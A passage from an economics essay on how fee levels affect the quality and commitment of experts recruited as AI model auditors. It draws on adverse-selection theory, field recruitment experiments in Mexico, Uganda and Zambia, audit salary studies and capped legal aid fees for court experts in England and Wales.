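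In Akerlof's example, each car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, yet no car sells at any price. The same arithmetic applies to auditors if experts' outside earnings range evenly from nothing to $4,000 a day and each expert's work is worth 1.5 times her outside earnings to the buyer. At a fee of $2,000, everyone who earns less than that elsewhere accepts. Their outside earnings average $1,000, so the buyer pays $2,000 for work worth $1,500 on average. Cutting the fee to $1,500 does not help, because average outside earnings fall to $750 and the work is worth $1,125. At any fee up to $4,000, the work is worth an average of three-quarters of the fee.

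The collapse depends on how much the buyer values the work. If an audit day were worth more than twice what the expert could earn elsewhere, any fee up to $4,000 would pay for itself. Catching a dangerous fault may well be worth that much to the public, but it may be worth much less to the company paying for the audit, which would bear only part of the harm.

*Job Queues and Layoffs in Labor Markets with Flexible Wages* (Weiss, 1980) applies similar reasoning to employment. In Weiss's models, more able workers require higher wages, and firms cannot measure ability precisely. A higher offer therefore raises the expected ability of whoever takes the job. This gives firms a reason not to cut wages even when applicants are queuing, and a rejected applicant cannot improve her chances by offering to work for less.

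Weiss opens with a case from 1975, when the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center planned to lay off 10% of its staff. The staff voted to take a 10% pay cut instead, but management refused on the grounds that "the best workers would quit". That is evidence of what managers believed, or at least what they told their staff. Because the pay cut never happened, nobody found out whether the best workers would have left.

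A later model, in *Involuntary unemployment and worker self-selection* (1988), requires only that workers with higher reservation wages tend to be more able. The firm knows this but cannot observe any particular worker's reservation wage or ability. The "efficiency wage" is the wage that buys the most ability per dollar. If it exceeds the lowest reservation wage, the firm does best to pay everyone the same and ration jobs when demand for its product is low.

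That condition does not hold in the original forty-expert example, where $600 buys more ability per dollar than any higher fee. When the example includes the five motivated experts, $1,000 is the best value. So a buyer who can make up for weaker auditors by hiring more of them may do best with a fairly low fee, even when there is adverse selection. The case for a high fee is stronger when a panel has a fixed number of seats, or when only the best auditors would find the faults that matter.

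Akerlof also describes institutions that counter uncertainty about quality. Guarantees move the risk from the buyer to the seller. Brand names let a disappointed customer retaliate by not coming back, and licences certify that doctors, barbers and others have a minimum level of skill. An AI auditor with little capital can hardly guarantee that a model is safe. Reputation and accreditation look more promising, but Akerlof warns that such institutions can concentrate power. In a field this small, a few trusted auditors could end up with most of the work.

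Able experts can also prove their quality. MIT lecture notes pair Akerlof's result with its rough inverse, the "Full Disclosure Principle". If sellers can easily and credibly prove their quality, the best ones do, and buyers then think less of everyone who stays silent. That gives the next best a reason to provide proof too, and so on down to the worst. For an auditor, the natural proof is a record of faults found in earlier audits. The confidentiality agreements that protect developers often prevent her from showing it, which makes good auditors harder to recognise.

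A queue of candidates may help to sort them by ability. In the model of *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Screening Device*, more productive workers are more willing to risk unemployment, so they are especially attracted to well-paid jobs with long queues. This applies to audit panels only if abler experts are more willing to risk ending up with no work. A consultant with a full diary might be, because she can easily replace a job she doesn't get, but she might also decide that queuing isn't worth her time.

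### Why low fees may select the committed

The opposite conclusion follows if experts differ mainly in how much they care about the work. Suppose forty experts could all earn $3,500 a day elsewhere. The ten most committed value the work at $2,900 a day, the next ten at $2,500, the next ten at $1,700 and the last ten at nothing. Their reservation fees are $600, $1,000, $1,800 and $3,500, as before. If commitment also makes people thorough, so that the chance of finding a serious fault falls in equal steps from 0.8 in the most committed group to 0.2 in the least, the average ability of those who accept is 0.80 at a fee of $600, 0.70 at $1,000 and 0.50 at $3,500.

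As Delfgaauw and Dur summarise it, *The Wage Differential between Nonprofit Institutions and Corporations: Getting More by Paying Less?* (Handy and Katz, 1998) models candidates who differ in both ability and motivation. The employer can test for ability but cannot tell who is motivated, so it commits itself to a low wage that only motivated people would accept. Low pay does not identify able people in the model, so an employer without a good test of ability could end up with dedicated but mediocre staff.

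A low fee need not mean a low total reward. *The Moral High Ground* (2007), a study of how directors of Canadian non-profits view pay differences, describes Handy and Katz's argument as combining lower money wages with benefits specific to the institution. For an AI evaluator, such a benefit might be access to an unreleased model or the right to publish. A safety researcher could value that at thousands of dollars a day, while someone who only wants the money would value it at nothing. Improving these terms would therefore attract committed people without attracting everyone else. A developer that offers a low fee and bans publication gives up this advantage.

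*Signaling and screening of workers' motivation* (Delfgaauw and Dur, 2007) models an employer with one vacancy and workers who differ in motivation but have identical alternatives. A higher wage makes it more likely that somebody suitable applies, but it also attracts less motivated people. If the employer cannot observe motivation and picks at random, the person it hires will be less motivated on average. If it can observe motivation, it hires the most motivated applicant, and the only drawback of a higher wage is the monetary cost. The same happens if applicants can credibly show how motivated they are, since each gains by doing so.

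In this model, offering the lowest possible wage is usually a mistake even when motivation is hidden, because the most motivated people may never see the invitation. Suppose the invitation reaches three in ten of the committed experts described above. An offer of $600 then brings in about three people, too few for a panel of five. An offer of $1,000 brings in about six, and their average ability is still 0.70. In a field as small as AI evaluation, a buyer who relies on low pay to attract committed experts seriously risks having nobody to choose from.

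Delfgaauw and Dur also found that Handy and Katz's result holds only if applying is free. A worker applies only if her chance of selection, multiplied by what she would gain from the job, at least covers the cost of applying. If the employer pays her no more than the least she would accept, she gains nothing and has no reason to apply. If applying has any cost, capping the wage is useless, and the employer does better to promise a minimum. The employer must make this promise before people apply, because once they have borne the cost, it could offer them less.

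Testing candidates without paying them is one such cost, and it can undo the benefit of the test. A two-day unpaid test costs $7,000 in lost earnings for one of the five motivated experts who would accept $1,000 a day but could earn $3,500. If she has a 50% chance of being selected for a 75-day audit, the fee must be about $190 a day higher to cover that loss on average. For a ten-day audit, it must be $1,400 a day higher. A weaker expert who earns $1,000 a day elsewhere loses only $2,000, so with the same chance of selection for the 75-day audit, she needs about $53 a day more. A fee of $1,100 a day for that audit would therefore be enough for the weaker expert to take the test, but not the better one.

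*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models how large a bonus an employer should offer for success. Everyone in the model is equally able, and employers can see who cares about which mission. The paper is sometimes grouped with these papers, but its model does not use low pay to sort people. A worker's effort equals her chance of success, and she chooses it to match the bonus plus her own satisfaction from succeeding. If her alternatives are poor, the employer's best bonus is half the difference between what success is worth to the employer and what it is worth to her, or zero if it is worth more to her.

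If success is worth 0.6 to the employer, a worker who cares only about money gets a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds with a probability of 0.3. A worker who values success at 0.2 gets a bonus of only 0.2 but succeeds with a probability of 0.4. Her motivation explains the better work, and cutting the first worker's pay would not create it. Once outside options are good enough, they determine the bonus, and the motivated worker accepts a bonus lower than the first worker's by exactly the amount she values success. So when AI developers raise their pay, even committed evaluators may need more money.

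In this model, a worker also puts in more effort for an employer who shares her mission than for one with a different cause. An evaluator who wants to know whether an AI model is dangerous would presumably work harder for a regulator who wants the same thing than for a developer who wants a quick release.

Heyes (2003), in *The Economics of Vocation*, asked why hospitals short of nurses don't raise wages, and answered that where work is a vocation, higher wages reduce the average quality of applicants. The published version, *The Economics of Vocation* (2005), says higher wages attract the "wrong sort" of people and extends the argument to job design in nursing and teaching. *Why a well-paid nurse is a better nurse* (2006) interpreted Heyes as arguing that nurses' wages should stay low, and disputed his economics. Fedele (2015), in *Well-Paid Nurses are Good Nurses*, objected that Heyes's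 result conflicts with the empirical evidence, and built a model that separates motivation by the work itself from motivation by outside rewards.

Heyes's claim about the average, even if right, does not justify keeping pay low. In the committed experts example, raising the fee from $600 to $1,000 lowers the average from 0.80 to 0.70, but the ten best people are still available, so the buyer loses quality only if it fails to pick them out. Similarly, a hospital that needs twenty nurses but can attract only ten benefits from hiring ten more, unless hiring them would be worse than leaving the posts empty.

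### What each side needs to be true

Whether a higher fee brings better people depends on how outside earnings and personal value change with ability. Suppose that each step up in ability adds $1,000 a day to what experts can earn elsewhere and $300 to what the work is worth to them. Reservation fees then rise by $700 a step, and low pay leaves the less able. If personal value rises by $1,200 a step instead, reservation fees fall by $200, and low pay attracts the best. More generally, when average ability rises or falls in a straight line with the reservation fee, a higher fee improves the average if

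Cov(a, r) > Cov(a, v)

where the covariance, Cov, measures how strongly two quantities rise and fall together. The theories of adverse selection assume that outside earnings dominate. In Delfgaauw and Dur's model, outside earnings are the same for everyone, which leaves only personal value.

Outside earnings rise with ability only if other employers can recognise ability and are willing to pay for it. AI developers probably can recognise it in their own engineers, whose work they see every day. But the ability they reward may not be the one an auditor needs, since being good at training models is different from being good at noticing that a safety test doesn't measure what its designers claim. If developers pay little extra for skill at auditing, people who have it will not be much more expensive than other experts, and a modest fee will deter fewer of them than developers' salaries suggest.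 University pay scales may further weaken the link between ability and outside earnings, since a brilliant statistician can earn much the same as a competent colleague.

The case for low pay rests on three assumptions. The first is that commitment makes people better at the work, or that the buyer can test their ability some other way. The second is that enough people will accept a low fee to fill the places. The third is that they accept it because they care about the work, though some may accept it because they can afford to. A fee of $500 a day could attract an indifferent researcher with a rich spouse and exclude a devoted one who needs $2,000 a day to cover a mortgage.

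Personal value also includes motives that a buyer would rather not attract. Someone might accept a low fee because she hopes the developer will hire her afterwards, or because she wants to learn its methods and use them elsewhere. In the model, these motives add to v and lower the reservation fee, just as a commitment to safety does. An applicant who wants a job at the company may be very able, but she has a reason to be lenient. Hospitals rarely have this problem with nurses. An audit buyer who treats willingness to work cheaply as proof of dedication could select the least independent applicants.

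A low reservation fee is therefore hard to interpret. Two experts may each offer to work for $1,000 a day, one because she thinks the audit is important and turned down $3,500 to do it, and the other because she had no better offer. A buyer relying on Weiss's model would suspect both, while a buyer relying on Handy and Katz's would welcome both. The buyer could ask each expert what work she is giving up and why, and check the answers with former employers or colleagues, but would still need to test whether she can find faults.

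## Whether higher pay draws better people

Theory alone cannot settle whether higher fees attract more capable people or only less committed ones. Ordinary pay data rarely settle it either, because employers that pay well often differ from others in more than pay. In each of three field experiments, in Mexico, Uganda and Zambia, recruiters advertised the same job on different terms in different places, assigning the terms at random. Differences between the groups of applicants should therefore come mostly from the terms.

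### Two salaries for one public job in Mexico

In 2011 Mexico's federal government set out to hire 350 community development agents, who would look for gaps in public services in 167 of the country's most marginalised municipalities. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) studied the recruitment in *Strengthening State Capabilities*. The government advertised in 106 towns and villages, mostly places with a small community college. It offered 5,000 pesos a month (then about $500) in 65 of them and 3,750 pesos in the other 41. Each place had only one salary, so that applicants would not all choose the higher one.

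The 2,254 applicants sat a three-hour exam. It tested reasoning with twelve abstract patterns, each missing a piece, and included a standard personality questionnaire. The researchers also used applicants' previous wages as a sign of ability, assuming that employers pay better workers more. To measure motivation, they used the exam to ask applicants how far they agreed with 40 statements about politics, public service and self-sacrifice, whether they had done volunteering or charity work, and how they would share an imaginary sum of money with a stranger.

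The higher salary attracted more capable people by most of these measures. Applicants at the high-salary sites had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their last job than those at the low-salary sites, who had earned about 3,480 on average. About 66% solved at least nine of the twelve patterns, compared with 57% at the low-salary sites. They were also more conscientious and emotionally stable. They were no better educated, perhaps because the government had advertised in college towns.

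Low-salary sites drew an average of 18 applicants and high-salary sites about 23, a difference small enough to be chance. Taken at face value, these averages mean that about ten applicants at a low-salary site solved nine or more patterns, compared with about fifteen at a high-salary site. On these figures, a salary one third higher went with nearly 50% more applicants who scored this well.

High-salary sites also drew fewer people with below-average scores. This is odd, because a higher wage should not by itself put anyone off. Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that weaker candidates expected tougher competition and decided the exam was not worth the trouble. If so, a generous offer can screen out some weaker candidates before the buyer tests anyone.

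Applicants offered the higher salary were no less motivated overall, but the evidence on motivation is more mixed. They scored slightly higher on the public-service questions, especially those about social justice. They were about as likely to have volunteered in the past year but roughly ten percentage points less likely to have done charity work. People who want a public job have an obvious reason to say they care about public service. Dal Bó and colleagues reply that applicants signed an honour code and that the pattern of answers does not suggest manipulation. Exaggeration would distort the comparison only if it were more common at one salary than at the other.

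The government then offered jobs to candidates picked at random from those who had solved at least seven patterns. At the lower salary, 43% accepted, and the higher salary raised this by 15 points. With 26.3% more applicants and a 35.2% higher acceptance rate, the government could fill about 71% more posts (1.263 × 1.352 ≈ 1.71) for 33% more pay. The ratio of 71% to 33%, about 2.15, is the elasticity of labour supply.

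Few people refused outright at either salary. Most of the difference in acceptance came from candidates whom recruiters could not reach three or four weeks after the exam, some of whom had perhaps taken other work. Higher pay also made candidates more willing to take distant jobs. Among those whom recruiters did reach, about 80% accepted a job less than 100 km from home at either salary. For jobs more than 200 km away, acceptance fell to 25% at the lower salary but stayed near 80% at the higher one.

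Dal Bó and colleagues' results support the view that low pay deters able people. But the study did not measure job performance, so it cannot show that the more able applicants became better agents.

### Advertised earnings and volunteers in Uganda

Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, found nearly the opposite. She worked with BRAC, a large development charity that was recruiting women in rural Uganda as part-time health promoters. The promoters visit households, teach families about health and check on mothers before and after birth. BRAC pays them no wage, but they earn a margin on the soap, salt, cooking oil and other goods they sell.

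Earnings vary with sales. In a typical month, existing promoters made between 7,000 and 200,000 Ugandan shillings, with an average of 30,000. BRAC could truthfully advertise the same job in three ways. One leaflet said that promoters earned "at least" 7,000 shillings, another gave the average, and a third said that they earned "up to" 200,000. BRAC recruits all its promoters from village microfinance groups, and it randomly assigned one leaflet to each of 315 newly formed groups (Deserranno, *Essays in Development Economics*, doctoral thesis, 2015).

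To find out what the leaflets led people to believe, Deserranno showed them to 6,844 women in 231 other villages. Those who saw the highest figure expected to earn about 30% more per hour than those who saw the lowest. They were also more likely to think that promoters took the job to earn money rather than to improve health in the village. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports in its summary *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* that 40.3% of the low-pay group held this view, and that it was 6.9 percentage points more common in the high-pay group. Seeing the higher figure did not lead women to expect longer hours or harder work, or make them less confident that they could do the job.

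In the groups where BRAC was recruiting, the high pay figure raised the number of applicants per vacancy from 2.2 to 3. Women who had never volunteered in health care were three times as likely to apply under the high figure as under the low one, while women who had volunteered were 36% less likely.

The acceptance condition assumes that the personal value of the work stays the same when the fee changes. In Uganda, that value apparently fell when pay rose. Suppose a motivated expert could earn $3,500 a day elsewhere but would accept $1,000 for this work because she values doing it at $2,500 a day. An offer of $1,500 makes her suspect that the work is a public relations exercise, and she now values it at only $1,800. The fee and the work are then worth $3,300 a day to her, less than she could earn elsewhere, so she declines.

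The same difference appeared among the women whom BRAC appointed. During training, Deserranno gave each a chance to donate part of a small attendance payment to a charity that distributes bed nets. Those recruited with the high figure gave 55% less than those recruited with the low one. They were also 14 percentage points more likely to drop out over two years. BRAC had appointed more women under the high figure, 105 compared with 95, but fewer of them were still working after two years.

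Some of them may have left because they were disappointed with the pay. The leaflets changed what women expected to earn but not what BRAC paid, so pay fell further short of expectations for those who had read "up to 200,000". Deserranno argues that the kind of person recruited explains most of the gap, since the gap is no longer statistically significant once she accounts for commitment. But the estimated gap shrinks by only 40%, so disappointment could explain much of the rest. The experiment also cannot show how promoters would have behaved if BRAC had paid them more.

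Her evidence on performance is harder to dismiss. Women with stronger social motives visited more households and carried out more checks on mothers, partly because they stayed in the job longer. Among promoters who had not dropped out, those with stronger social motives still did better on most measures. J-PAL reports that BRAC has since changed its recruitment to stress the voluntary side of the role and play down the earnings.

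The chance that nobody in a village applied was also about five percentage points higher under the low advertised figure than under the high one, and a village without a promoter gets no visits. The middle figure attracted more women without significantly deterring former volunteers, but the applicants BRAC appointed under it still donated less and were eight percentage points more likely to leave than those recruited under the low figure.

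### Career prospects in Zambia

Recruiters for a new government health post in Zambia varied the career prospects they advertised rather than the pay. In some districts, the recruitment materials stressed the chance of advancement. In the comparison districts, according to *Do-Gooders and Go-Getters*, an earlier version of the study, they stressed benefits to the community, which made the post look like the informal village health work people already knew.

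Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, found that career prospects attracted applicants who were less public-spirited on average, but only among the less talented. At the top, the applicants drawn by career prospects were more talented than the others and just as public-spirited, and they were the ones hired.

The American Economic Association reports that these recruits visited more households and organised more gatherings than colleagues recruited in the ordinary way, and that vaccinations, children's check-ups and births in health facilities rose significantly in the areas they served. Child malnutrition fell by 25%. Of the three experiments, this one gives the best evidence that a more attractive offer can improve results for the public, because Ashraf and colleagues tracked how the recruits' work affected people's health. It does not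 show what a higher salary would have done, since people who want a career may differ from those who want cash.

An invented example shows how a pool of applicants can get worse while the people hired get better. Suppose a plain advertisement attracts ten committed applicants with test scores from 41 to 50. A version that stresses careers attracts the same ten, plus eight uncommitted people who score 30 and two committed people who score 80. The average score falls from 45.5 to about 43, and the share who are committed falls from 100% to 60%. An employer with two posts and a good test is still much better off, because it hires the two who score 80. An employer that picks at random can expect lower scores and less commitment.

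### Why the three results differ

| | Mexico | Uganda | Zambia |
|---|---|---|---|
| What recruiters varied | Salary: 3,750 or 5,000 pesos a month | Which true earnings figure the leaflet gave | Whether the materials stressed careers or community |
| Ability | Higher among applicants | Little difference in education or outside earnings | Higher among those hired |
| Commitment | No overall loss among applicants | Lower among applicants and those hired | Lower among applicants, but not among the most talented |
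| Work after hiring | Not measured | Worse with high advertised earnings | Better with career prospects |

Deserranno explains the contrast by arguing that pay conveyed information about the job only in Uganda. BRAC was new to the villages and so was the job, which combined a social task with a commercial one. Women reading the leaflet had to guess which task mattered more, and the earnings figure gave them a clue. In Mexico and Zambia, the government, a well-known employer, was offering a salaried post with only one kind of task. Deserranno's explanation is plausible, and her survey of women's beliefs supports it for Uganda, but nobody tested it by advertising BRAC's job in villages that already knew BRAC well.

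The recruiters also differed in how much choice they had and how they used it. BRAC had two or three applicants for each post and chose one after a quick interview. Its officers favoured socially motivated women, but they could not appoint women who had never applied. The Mexican recruiters had more than six candidates per job and used a formal exam, but mainly to exclude the lowest scorers before drawing names at random. The agents they hired therefore closely resembled the applicant pool, so a better pool was worth paying for. In Zambia the recruits came from the top of the pool, where offering career prospects had brought benefits and no drawbacks.

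The link between ability and commitment also differed. In a model by Dal Bó and colleagues, a higher wage can attract applicants who are both more able and more committed. This happens if people who value public service more can also earn more elsewhere, and the difference in earnings is larger than the extra value they place on the work. The most committed people are then the first to turn down low pay. The results in Mexico fit this pattern, although the experiment did not measure commitment among people who never applied.

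BRAC recruited only literate members of microfinance groups, whose education and earnings probably varied little. Advertising higher pay could therefore do little to attract more able people, but it could still attract less committed ones. Deserranno suggests that better pay might bring in more skilled workers where abilities vary more. Her result is therefore weak evidence against paying more for work where the best people are far better than the rest.

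None of the three measured whether recruits would report an unwelcome finding, as an auditor must. The Mexican exam came closest, with questions about whether laws are meant to be broken and how likely a neighbour, a police officer or a stranger would be to return a lost wallet with the money still in it. Answers did not differ clearly between the two salaries. But Deserranno summarises a Danish study by Barfort and colleagues as finding that higher public-sector wages would attract more dishonest and less motivated candidates to public service.

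### Audit salaries and corrected accounts

Evidence from auditing itself is weaker because nobody assigned the salaries at random. Hoopes, Merkley, Pacelli and Schroeder (2018) found in *Audit Personnel Salaries and Audit Quality* that clients of large American audit firms tended to have to restate their accounts later more often when the office that audited them paid its staff less. A restatement is a company's public correction of figures it has already published, and it suggests that the auditor missed something.

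Restatements reflect real errors rather than somebody's opinion of the audit, but they count only errors that come to light. If nobody ever finds a client's mistake, the office's record stays clean. An office that finds last year's mistake and makes the client correct it adds a restatement to its record, even though this year's staff did their job well. Restatements are also so rare that a few clients can greatly change an office's rate. If two offices have 40 clients each, and 2 clients restate at one and 4 at the other, the second office has twice the rate because of only two companies.

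Better-paying offices may do better audits for reasons other than pay. They may have richer clients with competent finance departments, whose accounts contain fewer errors to begin with. They may be in cities where living costs are higher and where good graduates already want to live. An office with high fees can afford to pay its staff well and also give them more hours on each audit, and the extra hours might explain most of the difference in quality. Poor audits could also lead to low pay, if an office loses clients after a run of restatements and then holds down salaries. Statistical controls for client size or local wages reduce these problems but cannot remove differences that nobody has recorded.

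If higher salaries did improve audits, they may not have done so by attracting better people. Well-paid staff may work harder because they have more to lose, or stay long enough to know a client's business. In *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, a study of agricultural advisers in Sierra Leone, Voors, Humphreys and colleagues report that financial incentives and community monitoring both mattered, but that they had "no good news" on recruitment. A three-week audit is too short for the benefits of long service to appear, so a higher fee must either attract a better auditor or make the auditor more careful.

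A shortage of new accountants would make it even harder to tell how pay affects audit quality. If fewer graduates enter the profession, firms may raise salaries and still have to accept weaker candidates. Pay would then rise while audits got worse, even though they would have been worse without the raises. Comparing offices in the same year avoids some of this problem, but the offices with the worst staff shortages may also raise pay the most.

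An audit firm could test the question much as the Mexican government did. It could randomly choose which of two starting salaries to advertise at each of several similar offices, give every applicant the same test, and later plant known errors in practice files to see who found them. To tell whether higher pay drew better recruits or made people work harder, it could raise some of the lower-paid recruits to the higher salary after they joined. People who accepted different offers would now earn the same, so any remaining difference in their work would mostly reflect who had applied.

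### From long jobs to short audits

The Ugandan job is in some ways the most similar of the three to serving on an audit panel. Promoters worked about fifteen hours a week, usually alongside another occupation, for an organisation they hardly knew. An expert invited to audit an AI developer may likewise not know whether she will see anything important or whether anyone will act on her report. She might take a very high fee from the developer as an attempt to buy approval, but the same fee from a regulator as a sign that the work is hard and matters. A buyer can reduce this guesswork by explaining how it set the fee and stating what access and publication rights come with the work. An evaluator who has worked with the developer before will rely less on the fee as a clue.

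The Ugandan leaflets also suggest that advertising a maximum rate is risky. "Up to $5,000 a day" may be true and may bring more replies, but an expert who then receives $1,500 has a reason to leave or do the minimum. BRAC could replace a promoter who quit, but a buyer who loses the only specialist in model training halfway through a ten-day audit may not find another in time.

The Mexican government's trouble reaching candidates would probably be at least as great with senior experts, whose free weeks fill up quickly. If it had called people within days, it might have gained some of the same recruits without paying more. The size of the response to pay, however, may not carry over to senior experts. The average Mexican applicant was 27, only 14% had a job at the time, and the salary on offer would have been most people's main income. An established researcher already has a salary, and ten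 days' fees are small by comparison.

A former employee's other costs may also be far larger than any plausible raise. Raising a fee of $3,000 a day by a third adds $10,000 over ten days. This could persuade an academic to postpone some writing, but it wouldn't persuade a former employee to take the work if she must first lose $200,000 on a forced sale of shares. Her decision depends on the rule on shareholdings, and a buyer who kept raising the fee would mostly be paying more to people who had already agreed.

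It is difficult to offer career prospects for a few weeks' work. Zambia's health workers hoped to advance in the service that had hired them, so their ambition gave them a reason to do good work. If an auditor's best prospect is a job with the company she is auditing, her ambition may conflict with doing good work. A regulator could instead offer good auditors further assignments, provided it judged them by the faults they found rather than by how smoothly the audit went.

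Choosing well is harder with few candidates. Zambia's recruiters could turn down the weaker applicants attracted by career prospects, but a buyer who needs five AI auditors and has six applicants can reject only one. The average applicant's quality then matters almost as much as the quality of the best. Hiring from a small field is therefore more like recruiting in BRAC's villages than recruiting nationwide.

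The Mexican test of ability also had only twelve patterns, and Dal Bó and colleagues note that it usually cannot distinguish between people in the top 5%. An audit buyer most wants to tell people apart at that level, but almost everyone on a shortlist of senior specialists might get full marks. The higher salary clearly brought in more people who were good at reasoning, but that does not show that $5,000 a day attracts the one engineer who would notice a flaw that nine other excellent engineers had missed.

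## What capped fees did to the supply of court experts

In 2011 the British government fixed the hourly fees it would pay experts in publicly funded civil and family cases in England and Wales, and in 2013 it cut most of them by a fifth. Family lawyers now struggle to find doctors and psychologists who will report on children, and most of these lawyers blame the fees. The shortage is real, but it is hard to tell how much of it the fees caused, and harder still to tell whether the experts who continue to accept the work are worse than those who stopped.

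### How courts appoint and pay experts

Suppose a baby arrives at hospital with a fractured skull, and the local council asks a family court to take the child into care. The judge may need a radiologist to say how old the fracture is and what could have caused it. If the judge gives permission, the lawyers for the council, the parents and the child usually choose one radiologist jointly, agree on the questions and send the scans and other papers. The council pays its own share of the fee, and the Legal Aid Agency, which funds lawyers and experts for people who qualify for public help, normally pays the parents' and child's shares.

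The radiologist bills the solicitors, who claim the money from the Legal Aid Agency. *The Civil Legal Aid (Remuneration) Regulations 2013* (2013) set maximum hourly rates for most kinds of expert. A solicitor who wants to pay more should normally ask the Agency first. According to the Agency's *Guidance on the Remuneration of Expert Witnesses in Family Cases* (2026), she must show that the evidence is key to her client's case, and that either the material is complex enough to need someone very senior or very few experts could provide the evidence.

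The Agency also expects a request for approval if a child psychiatrist will spend more than 25 hours assessing one person, or a radiologist more than 10 hours on a report. A psychiatrist who spends 35 hours on a report but gets paid for 25 earns about £77 an hour instead of the official £108. The Agency pays nothing for secretarial work and at most £40 an hour for travel. It pays for a cancelled hearing only if the expert had less than 72 hours' notice.

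American federal courts have no such table for experts whom judges appoint under Rule 706. The judge can ask the parties to suggest names or choose someone else, and then sets a reasonable fee. Public funds cover the fee in criminal cases, and in most civil cases the parties pay it in shares the judge decides. The expert reports her findings to both sides, and either side can question her under oath.

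### Legal aid rates and market rates

Before 2011, English court officials followed guidance from 2003 that gave a range of fees for experts. Emery, an expert witness on retail fraud, wrote in *Expert witnesses are not getting a fair deal from legal aid* that the first detailed fee table, in 2011, paid most experts about 10% less than that guidance. The Ministry of Justice's *Transforming legal aid* then proposed cutting rates by another 20%, and the government did so for cases that started from December 2013. By Emery's figures, a fee of £100 in 2003 fell to £72, while prices rose by about half.

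The table gives hourly rates for civil and family cases, with the rate outside London first and the London rate second.

| Expert | From October 2011 | From April 2013 | From December 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child psychiatrist | £135 / £90 | £135 / £135 | £108 / £108 |
| Child psychologist | £126 / £90 | £126 / £126 | £100.80 / £100.80 |
| Paediatrician | £135 / £90 | £135 / £90 | £108 / £72 |
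| Radiologist | £135 / £135 | £135 / £135 | £108 / £108 |
| Neuroradiologist | £171 / £171 | £171 / £171 | £136.80 / £136.80 |
| Neurosurgeon | £171 / £90 | £171 / £90 | £136.80 / £72 |

London child psychiatrists got a large rise in April 2013, and even after the December cut they earned 20% more per hour than in 2011.

The December 2013 table still applied to family cases in June 2026, but in September 2020 the Legal Aid Agency issued new guideline rates for a few kinds of expert it accepts are scarce. Solicitors can pay these rates without asking first. A paediatric neuroradiologist, who interprets scans of children's brains, can now charge £180 an hour, and a London paediatrician £108. For criminal cases, the Agency's *Guidance on the Remuneration of Expert Witnesses in Crime Cases* (2026) lists rates that have been about 15% higher since September 2022. A psychiatrist outside London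 gets £124.20 an hour, still less than the 2011 rate of £135.

Private clients pay far more. The Law Society Gazette reported that expert witnesses surveyed by the training company Bond Solon in 2015 charged an average of £190 an hour for writing reports in civil cases, £110 in family cases and £103 in criminal cases. The family average was close to the legal aid rate for a child psychiatrist. Bond Solon's *Expert Witness Survey 2025*, which had 525 respondents, put the overall average at about £239 an hour, and Bond Solon gave an average of £254 for those who work in the civil courts. At the civil rate, a child psychiatrist would earn about £6,340 for 25 hours of work, compared with £2,700 from legal aid.

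The Law Society Gazette gave the 2025 average for experts in the criminal courts as £227 an hour, which is surprisingly high given the legal aid rates. This is probably because the survey asked for a single hourly rate, and many respondents work in several kinds of court. An expert who charges private clients £300 and accepts £124 from the Agency may well have answered £300.

### How bad the shortage is

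The fullest evidence comes from the *Final Report* (2020) of the Working Group on Medical Experts in the Family Courts. The group, made up of judges, lawyers and doctors, surveyed 297 lawyers and judges and 412 health professionals. Of the lawyers and judges, 92.5% had experienced a shortage of medical experts. About two-thirds reported a shortage of child psychiatrists, and similar numbers reported shortages of child psychologists and paediatricians. Nearly half reported a shortage of radiologists.

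Lawyers also described particular cases. In one, they contacted ten radiologists about a baby whose skull was fractured in January 2019. Only one would work at legal aid rates, and he could not report until August, although care cases are supposed to finish within 26 weeks. In another, the court twice postponed a hearing because nobody could find a paediatric radiologist, and the children spent four extra months under temporary orders.

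The group could not calculate a response rate for either survey because it did not know how many people had received the questions. Lawyers who had struggled to find an expert were presumably more likely to reply. The 92.5% is therefore a poor measure of how often searches fail, especially since it counts a lawyer who had one bad experience in fifty cases. Still, the group found complaints in every region, and the searches were described so specifically that only a great deal of exaggeration could explain them away.

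Surveys of experts also suggest that low fees put them off legal aid work. The New Law Journal reported that in the 2017 survey, over a third of experts who could take legal aid cases said they would refuse them. *Taking flight* (Solon, 2019) reports that a year later, one third had considered giving up expert work and two-thirds said they would stop doing legal aid cases if fees fell further. The government did not cut fees again, so we don't know whether they would have stopped. Experts have an interest in saying that low fees will drive them away, and Mark Solon's company earns its money by training them. But people who have already given up the work are unlikely to fill in a survey for expert witnesses, so these figures may miss many of those whom low fees put off.

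Some experts get more than the capped rate. Lawyers told the Working Group that councils routinely "top up" the fee so a case can proceed, in one instance by £5,000. This lets the court hear from an expert who would otherwise have refused, but it uses money the council could have spent on other services for children. Since February 2025, the Agency's guidance has said that councils should not have to make up the difference except in unusual circumstances.

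### How much of the shortage fees explain

The shortage of court experts began before the cap, so low fees may have made it worse after 2011 but cannot have started it. Litigation Letter's *Shortage of experts* says that the first annual report of the Family Justice Council, an advisory body that began work in 2004, already called the lack of experts a chronic and worsening problem. The Council's report attributed 12% of delays in the courts handling the more serious family cases to missing experts and late reports.

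Doctors and lawyers also disagreed about the causes. In the Working Group's survey, 84% of the legal respondents blamed legal aid rates. Health professionals could each choose up to five barriers. Financial barriers were their most common choice, but made up only about 36% of all their choices and included late payment, awkward invoicing and pension problems as well as the rate itself. Court procedures came next, followed by lack of training and support, and then criticism.

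Some of these other barriers have the same effect as a fee cut. One respondent had to invoice four or five bodies for a single report. Emery had prior authority for a fee of more than £5,000 and a court judgment in his favour, but expected to receive almost nothing because the law firm that owed him the money had gone bankrupt. He also travelled to Newcastle on a Sunday for a case that should have taken three days. The court called it off on Monday morning and offered him half a day's allowance.

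Other causes of the shortage have little to do with money. Most doctors who could give evidence work for the National Health Service, and 77% of the health professionals said they did not feel supported in court work by their trust or health board. Surgeries and clinics are hard to move when a judge changes a hearing date at short notice. If an employer refuses to release a surgeon, doubling her fee will not help unless she can do the work on her days off. Only 3% of the lawyers thought trusts' failure to allow time for the work was a cause. Lawyers might not hear about this problem, because an expert who declines may just say she is busy.

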